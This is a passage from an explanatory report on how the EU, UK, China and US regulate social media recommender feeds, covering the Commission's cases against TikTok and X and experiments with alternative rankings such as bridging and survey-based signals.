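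TikTok's explanation of its For You feed shows how little such disclosure can reveal. On a support page, TikTok lists three groups of factors: what users do (such as liking, sharing, and finishing or skipping videos), information about the video (such as sounds, hashtags and country), and information about the user (such as language, location and device). It says that users' interactions, which may include time spent watching, generally count for more than the other factors.

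Ana could learn from this TikTok support page that watching the man in the car to the end may bring her more videos like his. The page describes the ranking's inputs but leaves out the goal that the company's engineers named in "TikTok Algo 101", which was to add daily active users.

TikTok's explanation also gives no weights. In the earlier example of its formula, the value of a second of viewing determined whether a long argument ranked above a short joke. The same explanation would be true whatever value TikTok used. Article 27 requires platforms to explain why some criteria matter more than others, but it doesn't clearly require them to disclose the weights.

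### Can anyone check a risk report?

Article 34 requires a very large platform to assess the "systemic risks" of its service at least once a year, and before it introduces any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health, minors and people's well-being. The platform must consider how the design of its recommender systems affects each one. Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it finds, which may include testing and adapting the recommender. An independent auditor reviews the platform's compliance every year, and the platform later publishes its risk assessment and the audit report, minus anything it considers confidential.

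*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines how TikTok's 2025 report covers repeated exposure to similar videos, which TikTok calls "Concentrated Content". TikTok acknowledges that such exposure can harm well-being even when every video complies with its rules. However, it gives one set of ratings to a broad category that also includes extended use and social comparison. It rates that category's severity as medium-high and its probability as likely, and concludes that the risk falls from medium-high to medium after its countermeasures.

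A reader can't reconstruct the reasoning behind that conclusion. TikTok's main countermeasure is "dispersion", software that avoids showing a series of similar videos on sensitive themes, but the company doesn't disclose how much repetition it tolerates. As evidence for the medium rating, TikTok cites removals of videos that broke its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola points out that dispersion deals with videos that don't break the rules, so removals can't show whether it works.

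A better measure would count what users see. Suppose that, without dispersion, ten in every 1,000 users would see at least 50 weight-loss videos in a run of 200, and that with dispersion only four would. TikTok could then report that dispersion reduced the number of such users by 60%, and an auditor with access to the logs could repeat the count.

Companies also decide what their risk reports cover. X has produced three annual reports, and none of them assessed its chatbot Grok, according to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*. Vergnolle argues that X should have covered Grok, either as part of its service or as a related system. Vergnolle also found that X had classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". In late 2025 and early 2026, X's users used Grok to generate and share at least 23,000 such images.

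Candid reports create a different problem, because regulators can use them as evidence. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), its first fine under the DSA, records X's objection that using risk reports this way creates adverse incentives. The objection has some force, because a company that expects regulators to use its warnings against it has reason to write fewer of them. But doing so would be riskier if a vague report were also a breach, which the Commission is now testing against TikTok.

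### The feed without profiling

Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer, for each recommender system, at least one version that does not use profiling. EU privacy law defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person, such as their interests or behaviour.

The option Article 38 requires doesn't have to be a chronological feed, and it can still select for engagement. When a European user turns off personalisation on TikTok, the For You feed shows videos that are popular locally and around the world, so other people's reactions determine what appears. Article 38 therefore lets Ana keep her own history out of the ranking, but it doesn't let her choose a different objective.

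There is little public evidence on how many people use these options, partly because the DSA doesn't require platforms to report it. The nearest figure comes from Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X, where about 24% of the American participants were already using the chronological feed when the study began. That sample doesn't represent all of X's users, and X offers the feed in a visible tab, while the option is often harder to find on other platforms.

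In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make feeds without profiling easy to reach on Facebook and Instagram, and to preserve users' choice of feed. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom had brought the case. Both apps already offered such feeds, but users had to look for them, and the apps returned to the profiled feed when reopened. The ruling was interim and applied to Dutch users. Meta said it would appeal.

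Low take-up under such conditions would not show that people prefer the profiled feed. Meta would probably lose money if many people switched away from it, because people in its 2020 experiment used the apps less with a chronological feed.

### Data for researchers and regulators

Article 40 creates three routes to a platform's data. The Commission and national regulators can demand data to check compliance and require a company to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its recommender. In January 2025, for example, the Commission told X to hand over internal documents on its recommender and to preserve records of future changes.

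The second route gives researchers, including those at non-profit organisations, access to data that is already public on the platform. They can use it to study what spreads, but not what individual users saw.

Researchers who need private data have to go through a vetting procedure, which opened on 29 October 2025 when the Commission's detailed rules took effect. It works as follows:

1. A researcher at a university or similar organisation applies through an EU portal, showing that the project concerns systemic risks in the EU and that the data will be secure.
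2. The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base decides whether to make a formal request. For most large platforms that is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. It has 80 working days, or about 16 weeks.
3. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that access would endanger security or trade secrets. It must propose an alternative.
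4. The regulator decides, and the researcher gets the data, often in a secure environment. The results must be freely available to the public.

The rules give examples of data that researchers may request, including records of what individual users saw, the data used to personalise recommendations and the results of tests on new features. This data could fill gaps that audits leave. A researcher could use test results, for instance, to see which changes a company had rejected because they reduced engagement. But the procedure is slow, and journalists can't normally use it.

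X's fine was partly for obstructing the simpler route, which gives researchers access to public data. According to *EU-Kommission hält TikTok-Feed für schädlich* (Ströbele Romero, 2026), the Commission preliminarily found in October 2025 that this access did not work properly at TikTok and Meta either.

### What the Commission fined X for

On 5 December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million on three grounds (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*). X sold its blue checkmark without verifying buyers, which misled users. Its public archive of advertisements was hard to use and contained errors. It also obstructed researchers who wanted public data.

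None of these grounds concerned what X's feed selects for. In its decision, the European Commission discusses "artificial algorithmic amplification" only as part of the case about checkmarks. The section on researchers is more relevant to anyone studying the feed, because it covers restrictive eligibility rules, low limits on how much data they could collect, and a ban on collecting it independently.

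X, its parent company xAI Holdings and Elon Musk each filed an appeal at the EU's General Court on 16 February 2026 (Agence Europe, *X challenges €120 million fine imposed on it under DSA*). In July the EU nevertheless accepted X's proposed measures to correct the breaches (Boursorama, *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025*, 2026). In September the US Justice Department announced that it had applied to support X in court (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026). The Commission said it would defend its decision.

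The case about X's ranking is separate and unresolved. Since December 2023, the Commission has been investigating how X manages the risks from its recommender systems. On 26 January 2026, it extended that investigation to cover X's switch to a recommender based on Grok's technology (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). On the same day, it opened another investigation into whether X had assessed the risks of Grok itself.

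### The case against TikTok's feed

The Commission has issued three sets of preliminary findings against TikTok in 2026.

| Date | Subject | What the Commission wants |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February | Addictive design, including infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the personalised recommender | Screen-time breaks, an end to infinite scroll after a time, and changes to the recommender |
| 24 July | Minors' accounts | Private settings by default, and no recommending of minors' videos to other users |
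| 6 November | "Rabbit holes" in the For You feed | Less reliance on viewing time and more on what users say they want |

The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) reported in February that TikTok had disregarded how long minors use the app at night and how often people open it, an omission that outsiders could not have measured. Both can indicate compulsive use.

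In November the Commission addressed ranking directly. It argued that when someone repeatedly watches or likes videos about weight loss, TikTok's system treats this as interest and recommends more. Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) quotes the Commission's view that the feed's ranking puts users' viewing time "over their choice to see less of certain content".

Investigators chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day". Officials said such videos can look harmless individually but do damage through repetition, especially to young and vulnerable people. The Commission's complaint is therefore about the concentration of these videos in a feed, and doesn't depend on the feed becoming steadily more extreme, for which the evidence is weaker.

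The Commission found that TikTok had not properly assessed this risk and that its safeguards were inadequate. According to Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, the Commission told reporters that dispersion is ineffective, refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and the "Not interested" button stops working after a while. Independent audits partly support this. In Kaplan and colleagues' tests, the button greatly reduced how often a topic appeared, but in some runs the topic returned once an account watched it again.

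To reach these findings, the Commission obtained TikTok's internal documents, examined some 20,000 videos and consulted specialists in mental health and system design. One official told reporters that the testing "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". So a regulator can build a case on what a feed does without knowing its weights. But the Commission keeps its test methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them, so outsiders can't yet judge how strong the evidence is. The Commission has to show only that TikTok handled a foreseeable risk badly, not that the feed made particular people ill.

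TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said they distort its platform's architecture and its commitment to safety (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). It said it gives users direct and intuitive control over what they see. In February, it had called the findings on addictive design "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

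"Preliminary" means the Commission has set out its objections but not ruled on them, so TikTok doesn't yet have to change anything. TikTok can inspect the Commission's file and reply in writing, and the Commission must consult a board of national regulators before deciding. The case could end with a formal decision and a fine, with binding promises from TikTok, or with no action. In December 2025, TikTok settled an earlier dispute about advertising transparency by making such promises.

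There is no deadline for a decision on TikTok's feed. In X's case, almost 17 months passed between the preliminary findings of July 2024 and the fine. At that pace, the TikTok decision would come in the spring of 2028. The maximum fine is 6% of annual revenue. Stokel-Walker cites a report that TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would put the maximum at about $11 billion. Ströbele Romero notes that past fines have been far below the maximum, and that the Commission says it wants to fix the problem rather than punish TikTok.

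### What "less viewing time" would mean in the formula

The Commission's suggestion that TikTok disable viewing time as a signal is unusually specific, and TikTok's simplified formula shows what it might do. With the example weights used earlier, setting the value of each second to zero gives these scores:

short joke: 5 × 0.10 + 10 × 0.010 + 1 × 0.9 = 1.50

long argument: 5 × 0.04 + 10 × 0.005 + 1 × 0.7 = 0.95

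Removing viewing time from the ranking formula can change which video ranks first, but viewing time can also affect a feed in other ways. TikTok could define a "play" as a view above a certain length, retrieve candidates similar to videos the person had finished, or test every change by its effect on time spent. An order that removed only the viewing-time term would leave all of these in place. It would also leave likes in the formula, so someone who liked sad videos could still get a feed full of them. To be effective, the order would have to cover how the platform defines a play, retrieves candidates and tests changes, as well as the ranking weights, or limit the result, such as how many similar videos a person may get in a row.

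In September 2026, the Commission proposed a broader rule in its KIDS Act. Under this rule, engagement signals could no longer be a platform's only basis for choosing what to show children. Officials told reporters that the TikTok investigation had inspired this provision. Because it would prohibit only sole reliance on engagement signals, and most value models already include some signals of quality, a platform might comply by adding a small term for stated preferences and leaving the rest of its model unchanged. The EU is still negotiating the proposal. A planned Digital Fairness Act, whose draft the Commission had scheduled for 11 November, may also require controls for turning off autoplay and infinite scroll.

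### Britain and China

The UK's Online Safety Act concentrates on children and illegal content. Since July 2025, platforms that children are likely to use have had to assess the risks to those children. Under Ofcom's codes of practice, a service with a medium or high risk of showing harmful content should keep material such as the promotion of suicide, self-harm and eating disorders out of children's feeds. It should also give other harmful material, such as violent content, less prominence. Companies may use different measures if these protect children equally well. Fines can reach £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

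Ofcom can also require a company to demonstrate its algorithms, including by letting Ofcom watch a test remotely. This lets the regulator see how a ranking system responds without making the code public. For adults, the Act does little about how platforms rank legal posts. In 2025 a committee of MPs found the Act inadequate for dealing with ranking that spreads harmful but lawful posts. A law passed that year lets ministers create a right of access for researchers, but does not itself create that right.

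China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, cover all four kinds of intervention. Providers must tell users the basic principles and purpose of their algorithms, and offer either a version that doesn't use personal characteristics or an easy way to switch recommendations off. They must also let users select or delete the tags that describe their interests. The rules forbid models that lead users into addiction.

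A provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China within ten working days of launching it. The filing includes the type of algorithm and the company's own safety assessment. The regulator published its first list of 30 algorithms in August 2022, including one from TikTok's Chinese sister app, Douyin. The public entries give short descriptions, with less information than the government receives.

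The same rules require platforms to promote "mainstream values", which in China means values the Communist Party approves. Chinese regulators therefore limit engagement ranking partly so that they can steer feeds politically. European and American critics of feed regulation often warn that governments could use it this way, and China's government already does. The Chinese example also shows that an app can keep hundreds of millions of users when the law requires an off switch and a public register.

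### Whose speech is a feed in the United States?

The United States has no general federal law on feed ranking. What states can do depends partly on whether the First Amendment protects ranking as speech, and whether Section 230, a 1996 law that shields online services from liability for what their users post, also covers recommendations.

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that restricted how platforms moderate posts. It sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined the full range of services the laws covered. The majority also explained that a platform engages in protected expression when it applies its own content standards in compiling a feed. It explicitly left open whether this is also true of feeds that respond solely to how users behave.

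This gives companies an odd incentive to add signals of quality to their rankings. Doing so strengthens their argument that the ranking is speech, and therefore their defence against regulation. The argument would be weaker for a feed that optimised for engagement alone.

Eight weeks later, a federal appeals court decided *Anderson v. TikTok*. Ten-year-old Nylah Anderson had died after attempting a "blackout challenge" that appeared in videos TikTok recommended to her. The court reasoned that if ranking is a platform's own speech, Section 230 does not protect it, because that law covers only speech by others. It allowed parts of her mother's lawsuit to continue but did not find TikTok liable. In 2025, another federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 did bar a claim about Facebook's recommendations, so a platform's protection depends partly on where someone sues it.

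From January 2027, New York's SAFE for Kids Act will bar platforms from giving under-18s an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. The law defines this as a feed that selects or ranks users' posts using information associated with the user or their device, with exceptions including searches and accounts the user has chosen to follow. A teenager could still have a chronological feed.

The definition in New York's law covers personalisation for any purpose. A feed that used survey answers to predict which posts a teenager would find worthwhile could fall under it as easily as one that maximised viewing. The law will be easier to enforce than a ban on ranking for engagement, because investigators only need to find out what data a feed uses, but it may also discourage better forms of personalisation. In September 2025 a federal appeals court mostly declined to block a similar law in California,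 reasoning that whether a personalised feed is expressive depends on how it works.

Several federal bills are pending. The Kids Off Social Media Act would stop platforms from using personal data to recommend content to under-17s. The Algorithm Accountability Act would make large platforms take reasonable care to prevent their recommendations from causing foreseeable injury or death, and let victims sue. Both will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

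Juries have moved faster. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing their services and awarded a young woman $6 million. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial. Because of Section 230, jurors could not hold the companies responsible for what other users had posted, so her lawyers focused on features such as infinite scroll and autoplay. Both companies disputed the verdict. In the same week, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a case about whether it had misled the public about children's safety.

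Damages make harmful design more expensive without setting rules for how a company ranks its feed. If thousands of similar claims succeeded, the cost could exceed what some features earn. Settlements can include design changes, but EU officials told Martin that TikTok's recent settlement in Alabama "does not go as deep" into the recommender as their own case.

### Free speech and trade secrets

American companies also use the First Amendment to resist disclosure. Courts generally let governments require businesses to publish factual, uncontroversial information about their services, unless the requirement is unjustified or too burdensome. In 2024 a federal appeals court sided with X in its challenge to a California law that made platforms report whether and how they define categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The court reasoned that these reports would force companies to express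 opinions on contested subjects.

By that reasoning, a rule requiring a platform to publish its reply weight, which is a number, would be easier to defend than one requiring it to judge its own effect on democracy. Much of the EU's system depends on such judgements, so an American state that copied Article 34 would probably face a serious constitutional challenge. Companies could still argue that publishing weights would reveal editorial decisions, and *Moody* gives that argument some support.

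Confidentiality is the main obstacle to disclosure in the EU. Platforms may remove confidential information from the public versions of their risk and audit reports, but they must send regulators the full versions and explain the cuts. They may also object to a researcher's request for data to protect trade secrets. But the preamble to the Digital Services Act states that commercial interests should not lead them to refuse data that a project needs.

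The EU's highest court took a similar approach in February 2025, in a case about automated credit scoring. It ruled that people have a right to understand how a company used their data to reach an automated decision about them, and that a complicated formula is not an adequate explanation. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation. The ruling concerns decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, which probably excludes the order of posts in a feed. But the same procedure would work for a value model, since a regulator could see the weights and decide which ones a company has good reason to hide.

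## Can a feed be ranked for other goals without losing its users?

A platform can rank partly for other goals and keep its users, and some quality signals have increased use in the long run. The evidence is better for adding goals to engagement ranking than for replacing it. In experiments, alternative rankings have made feeds less hostile and slightly reduced polarisation. Use rose slightly under some of these rankings and fell slightly under others, but one that promoted posts both Republicans and Democrats would value cut time on X by about a sixth.

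### Predicting survey answers

The smallest change keeps the usual value model and adds a term:

s(c) = Σ_j w_j p_j(c) + v a(c)

Here a(c) is this user's predicted answer to a survey question about item c, and v is the weight on that answer. The platform trains a model on a small sample of survey answers, as YouTube does with its star ratings.

Facebook's short-video feed now has a model that learns from user feedback, according to Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026). Randomly chosen viewers answer the question "How well does this video match your interests?" on a five-point scale, PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026) reports. Meta says the model raised engagement, retention and satisfaction, and showed people more niche videos.

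Predictions of how users would answer survey questions are rough. One platform at the industry workshop behind *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* reported a typical correlation of 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions account for about 4% of the variation. They can still help when a company applies them to billions of posts. In a 15-day Facebook test in 2020, ranking political posts partly by whether users were predicted to call them "worth your time" cut views of misinformation by 12%, although the question doesn't mention accuracy.

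### Approval from both sides

Bridging-based ranking promotes posts that people in opposing groups both approve of. One simple rule scores each post by the lower of the two groups' approval rates:

bridging score = min(a₁, a₂)

Suppose Ana's town has equal numbers of the mayor's critics and supporters, and two posts are competing for the top of the feed.

| Post | Critics who approve | Supporters who approve | Average | Bridging score |
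|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry post about the mayor's expenses | 90% | 30% | 60% | 30% |
| Timeline of the plant's safety warnings | 55% | 50% | 52.5% | 50% |

Ranking by average approval puts the angry post first, while the bridging rule puts the timeline first. If critics made up 80% of the town, the angry post's average would rise to 78% and the timeline's to 54%, but the bridging scores would stay the same because the rule gives small and large groups equal weight.

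### Credibility and extreme accounts

Another approach starts from the platform's finished list and moves doubtful posts down. Bayiz, Amini and Topcu (2026), in *Pareto Optimal Re-ranking with Semi-Automated Content Credibility Detection*, look for the order that maximises

Σ_p λ^p c_p − αD

In this formula, c_p is the credibility of the post in position p, from 0 to 1, and λ^p is the chance that the reader reaches that position. D is the total number of places that posts have moved, and α is the penalty for each place. Suppose λ is 0.8 and the platform's top three posts have credibilities of 0.3, 0.9 and 0.8.

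| New order | Places moved | Score if α = 0.06 | Score if α = 0.04 | Score if α = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0 | 1.226 | 1.226 | 1.226 |
| First post drops to second | 2 | 1.202 | 1.242 | 1.282 |
| First post drops to third | 4 | 1.146 | 1.226 | 1.306 |

The doubtful post stays first at the highest penalty, drops one place at the middle one and goes to the bottom at the lowest. The method needs only the platform's order, not its scores, so a browser extension could apply it. It uses information about the claims, while Li and Gao's gate uses only predicted reactions. The method's own scores combine Community Notes contributors' verdicts with a language model's assessment of the post against news articles.

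Bayiz and colleagues define credibility as the chance that a random human rater would find a post not misleading, so a widely believed falsehood could score well. They tested the method on stored X posts, so their results can't show whether readers would stay.

A feed can also become less toxic if it limits the accounts that post most. Suppose a few prolific accounts write 50 of the 100 posts in Ana's network, and 20% of their posts are toxic, compared with 2% of everyone else's. Then 11% of the posts in her feed are toxic. If the software shows only half of the prolific accounts' posts, the share falls to 8%, without the software having to judge what any post says.

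### Instructions in plain words

Language models let people describe the feed they want. Barua and colleagues tested one such tool for YouTube Shorts, Compass, with 15 people. A user might ask for more "scientific fun facts", and Compass turns the request into criteria and checks each video against them. It then inserts or removes videos, and simulates watching and liking so that YouTube's recommender adapts. Participants whom Compass prompted for feedback spent 58.7% of their viewing time on videos they wanted, compared with 21.0% for those who had to start adjustments themselves.

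Workshop participants said that no more than a few percent of users adjust their ranking controls on most platforms. The default setting matters far more. According to a 2021 Meta document, 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to switch the option on, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default.

### Three feeds on Bluesky

The social network Bluesky lets outsiders build feeds, so researchers there can test a ranking without the company's help. William Brady and colleagues recruited 2,000 Democrats and Republicans who were active on Bluesky and randomly gave each one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 US election. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes them:

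- The engagement feed imitated the ranking on large platforms.
- The chronological feed served as the baseline.
- The "diversified extremity" feed ranked super-posters lower, made toxic posts less likely to appear and made constructive ones more likely.

The engagement feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election and nearly 80% more after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) puts the increase in political posts after the election at 57.3%, so the larger figure may mainly reflect outrage. The diversified feed contained less toxicity and outrage than the engagement feed throughout.

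The two sources describe the diversified feed differently. Kellogg Insight quotes Brady saying that the team made no top-down decision about content and only reduced the influence of extreme users. If so, the fall in toxicity shows how much of it comes from a few users. But the university's description implies that the software also demoted toxic posts directly, which would explain part of the fall.

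People with the engagement feed thought their network was more hostile to the other party than people with the chronological feed did. They also misjudged how acceptable others found toxic posts, though the two accounts differ on whether they overestimated or underestimated it. Kellogg Insight reports that they underestimated their network's tolerance of toxicity, which fits the university's remark that the direction surprised the researchers. Brady suspects that users saw toxic posts drawing angry replies and concluded that most people disapproved.

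After the election, people with the diversified feed enjoyed Bluesky more than those with the engagement feed. The feeds made no significant difference to how much people posted, liked or shared. This could mean that a platform can diversify its feed without reducing activity, or that the researchers' engagement feed was much weaker than a commercial one, which companies tune on billions of reactions. Bluesky's users also lean left, and eight weeks is too short to measure retention.

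### Consensus is not accuracy

*Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen, 2024) describes an experiment, published in full in 2026, that tested whether a ranking rule changes what people believe. About 500 Americans first voted on 72 short arguments, 12 on each of six topics. Three topics were matters of opinion, such as whether religion has been good for humanity, and three were forecasts, such as whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record. Another 1,000 people then rated their beliefs on a scale from 0 to 100, read three of the arguments on each topic and rated their beliefs again.

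| Feed | Which three arguments a liberal would see |
|---|---|
| Random | Any three |
| Engagement | Those with the most votes, up or down |
| Personalised engagement | Those with the most upvotes from liberals |
| Bridging | Those with the most even ratio of liberal to conservative upvotes |
| Intelligence-based | Those with the most conservative upvotes and liberal abstentions combined |

The intelligence-based feed is meant to show people good arguments that their own side has overlooked. Burton and colleagues included it because agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy. Suppose two people put the chance that July 2023 would set a heat record at 20% and 80%, and both move to 40% after reading the same posts. They now agree, but their average estimate has fallen from 50% to 40%, which is less accurate because July 2023 did set the record.

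The personalised engagement feed left people with more polarised and less accurate beliefs than any of the other four feeds, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized*. Yet people who saw that feed rated its posts as more insightful. A platform that chose a feed by asking people whether posts were insightful would therefore have picked the one that led to the least accurate beliefs, so survey signals, like engagement, can be a poor guide to accuracy.

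The bridging feed increased consensus and the intelligence-based feed improved accuracy, but each did so only on some topics. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* describes the support for both effects as partial and highly dependent on the topic. The accuracy result rests on only three forecasts, so it could change with different questions. Participants had to read what they were given, so the experiment can't show whether they would have kept using any of these feeds.

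### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

The first experiment to compare several alternative rankings on several existing platforms ran from September 2024 to February 2025. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, chose three ranking methods through a competition and added two of their own. A browser extension applied the five methods to Facebook, X and Reddit feeds. Of the 9,386 Americans in the experiment, 2,729 were in a control group whose feeds kept the platforms' order.

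- **Uprank Bridging** moved up posts and comments that a classifier scored high for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** also subtracted points for insults, moral outrage and similar qualities.
- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaced the most political fifth of posts, mainly with ones that defied expectations, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democrat.
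- **Diverse Approval** replaced political and social posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value. The model rated each post from 1 to 5 for an average Republican and an average Democrat, and the lower rating was the post's score.
- **Add News** inserted posts from 95 reliable outlets, up to 15% of the feed.

The table shows the effects on survey answers in standard deviations and on use in minutes a day. Bold figures are statistically significant at the 5% level.

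| Ranking method | Polarisation | Reported experience | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | **−0.042** | −0.016 | **−0.37** | **+0.48** | **−0.22** |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | **−0.064** | **−0.46** | **+0.36** | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | **−0.51** | +0.01 |
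| Add News | **−0.044** | **−0.068** | **−0.38** | +0.19 | −0.04 |

Across all five methods, polarisation fell by a statistically significant 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other one narrowed by about 1.5 degrees out of 100, which just misses significance at the 5% level. About half of the change in attitudes came from cooler feelings towards people's own party. The overall change is similar in size to the effect Piccardi and colleagues found when they moved hostile posts down on X.

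The team found no significant effect on well-being, empathy for the other side, news knowledge, support for political violence, or beliefs about the other side's support for it. Even Add News did not significantly improve news knowledge. If the rankings did nothing and the ten primary outcomes were independent, there would still be a 40% chance of at least one significant result by luck. All five methods moved polarisation in the same direction, which is some reassurance, but their results are not fully independent because they shared a control group.

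People also reported slightly worse experiences on questions such as whether they had learned something useful or seen something bad for the world. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes accounted for most of this effect. Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be upsetting and that the inserted posts may have displaced posts people valued.

The changes in use are small in minutes but larger as a proportion, because participants averaged only about 5.5 minutes a day on Facebook, 3 on X and 1.8 on Reddit through the extension. The "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" method raised time on X by about 16% and lowered it on Facebook by about 7%. The paper's headline result is a rise of 0.32 minutes on X across all five methods. However, the paper reports nearly the same estimates for the two Uprank methods alone, so one set is probably a mistake. The five separate estimates for X average only 0.13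 minutes. The evidence that such rankings preserve engagement is therefore weaker than the headline result suggests, and it varies by method and platform.

### Short-term losses and long-term gains

Platforms can run much longer tests than academics can. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality signals, mainly by switching off its penalties for clickbait and for sites full of advertisements. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users.

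YouTube saw the same reversal when it demoted "trashy" or tabloid-style videos. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it was higher than among users without the change.

Neither case shows that a platform can do without engagement prediction. Twitter's long-running chronological group saw about 38% fewer posts a day than users with the ranked feed, and several platforms at the workshop reported that such losses lasted for months or years. Workshop participants also said that effortful or deliberate reactions, such as long comments and bookmarks, predict retention better than quick ones, so a platform could make some progress by changing which kinds of engagement it counts.

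There is less public evidence on surveys. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models was associated with higher retention, but the workshop paper found no clear public evidence of this. Meta has since published some in its announcement about Reels, though Meta also built the model.

### What platforms have adopted

Platforms already make wide use of quality signals and predicted survey answers. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop used surveys about individual items in 2024. Facebook has also tested a model that predicts dislikes from clicks on the small "X" that hides a post. The model raised the share of posts that people called worth their time by 3.3% and cut "viral inflammatory content" by 8–10%.

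The best-known uses of bridging apply to only part of a feed. X uses it to choose which Community Notes to display, and Meta has used it to help rank comments. In 2020 Facebook found that comments that appealed to a politically diverse audience tended to be much higher in quality than those that appealed to one side.

Some public broadcasters and small services also use alternatives to engagement ranking. The Knight-Georgetown Institute gives the example of Sill, a news aggregator that shows stories trending among the people a user follows on Bluesky or Mastodon.

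### Who chooses the values?

Someone has to decide which groups a feed should bridge. The American experiments used the two parties, but the important division in Ana's town might be between people who work at the plant and people who live beside it. A post that Republicans and Democrats both like could still anger one of those groups.

Workshop participants noted that a company can try different wordings of a survey question until it finds an innocuous one that justifies a more controversial demotion of content. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. This may have been sensible, but users who answered would not have known what the question was for.

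Engagement ranking also requires such decisions, because its weights are judgements. The objection is a better argument for publishing the groups, questions and weights than for keeping the current ones.

### Can people game the new signals?

People already manipulate ranking signals such as user reports. Researchers found in 2019 that some Twitter users reported posts strategically to help themselves or a cause. Platforms respond by capping how much such signals count or by giving less weight to users they don't trust. Surveys are harder to manipulate because the platform chooses whom to ask. To fake a bridging score, which measures approval across opposing groups, a campaign would need accounts that pass as members of both, which is harder than faking likes but not impossible.

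Automated judgements of quality are easier to game. Stray and colleagues dropped a classifier for "nuance" because it mostly detected long comments. If a platform had adopted it, people could have raised their posts' ranking by padding them. In *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the challenge's organisers expect creators to respond to a new ranking by posting more constructively, which would make the ranking's effects larger than in the experiment. That depends on whether creators find it easier to write constructive posts than to write posts that the classifier wrongly scores as constructive.

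### Does bridging favour bland posts?

It can. If 80% of the mayor's critics and 78% of the supporters like a photograph of a sunset, the photograph scores 78% and easily beats the timeline of safety warnings. The ratio rule in Burton and colleagues' experiment has a worse problem, because a post liked by only 5% of each group is perfectly balanced and would also beat the timeline.

Diverse Approval had protections against both. It compared only posts about political or social issues, and a post needed a score of at least 3 out of 5 from each party for being "valuable, interesting, and engaging". Time on X still fell by a sixth. Challenging Stereotypes also replaced political posts with ones from unfamiliar sources, but time on X rose, so the drop may not be because users missed posts from accounts they follow. Blandness is a plausible explanation, although the study didn't test it.

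Bridging can also rank accurate news low when only one side welcomes it. If a reporter proved that a mayor had ignored a safety warning, the mayor's critics would share the story but supporters might reject it, and it would then get a low score despite the evidence.

### Volunteers and ordinary users

Stray and colleagues contacted more than 250,000 people to recruit 9,386 participants, 62% of whom were Democrats or leaned that way. Only 3,739 completed the final survey. Random assignment still makes the comparison between feeds fair, and completion rates were similar across the groups. But people willing to install and keep a researcher's extension may be unusually patient with a changed feed. All participants, including those in the control group, also had to tolerate a delay of one or two seconds when a feed loaded.

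The extension worked only on computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones. A participant who disliked the new ranking could have switched to the unaltered phone app, and the study would have recorded that as less use even though the platform had lost nothing. Conversely, people may have tolerated a worse feed on their computers because they still had the usual one on their phones.

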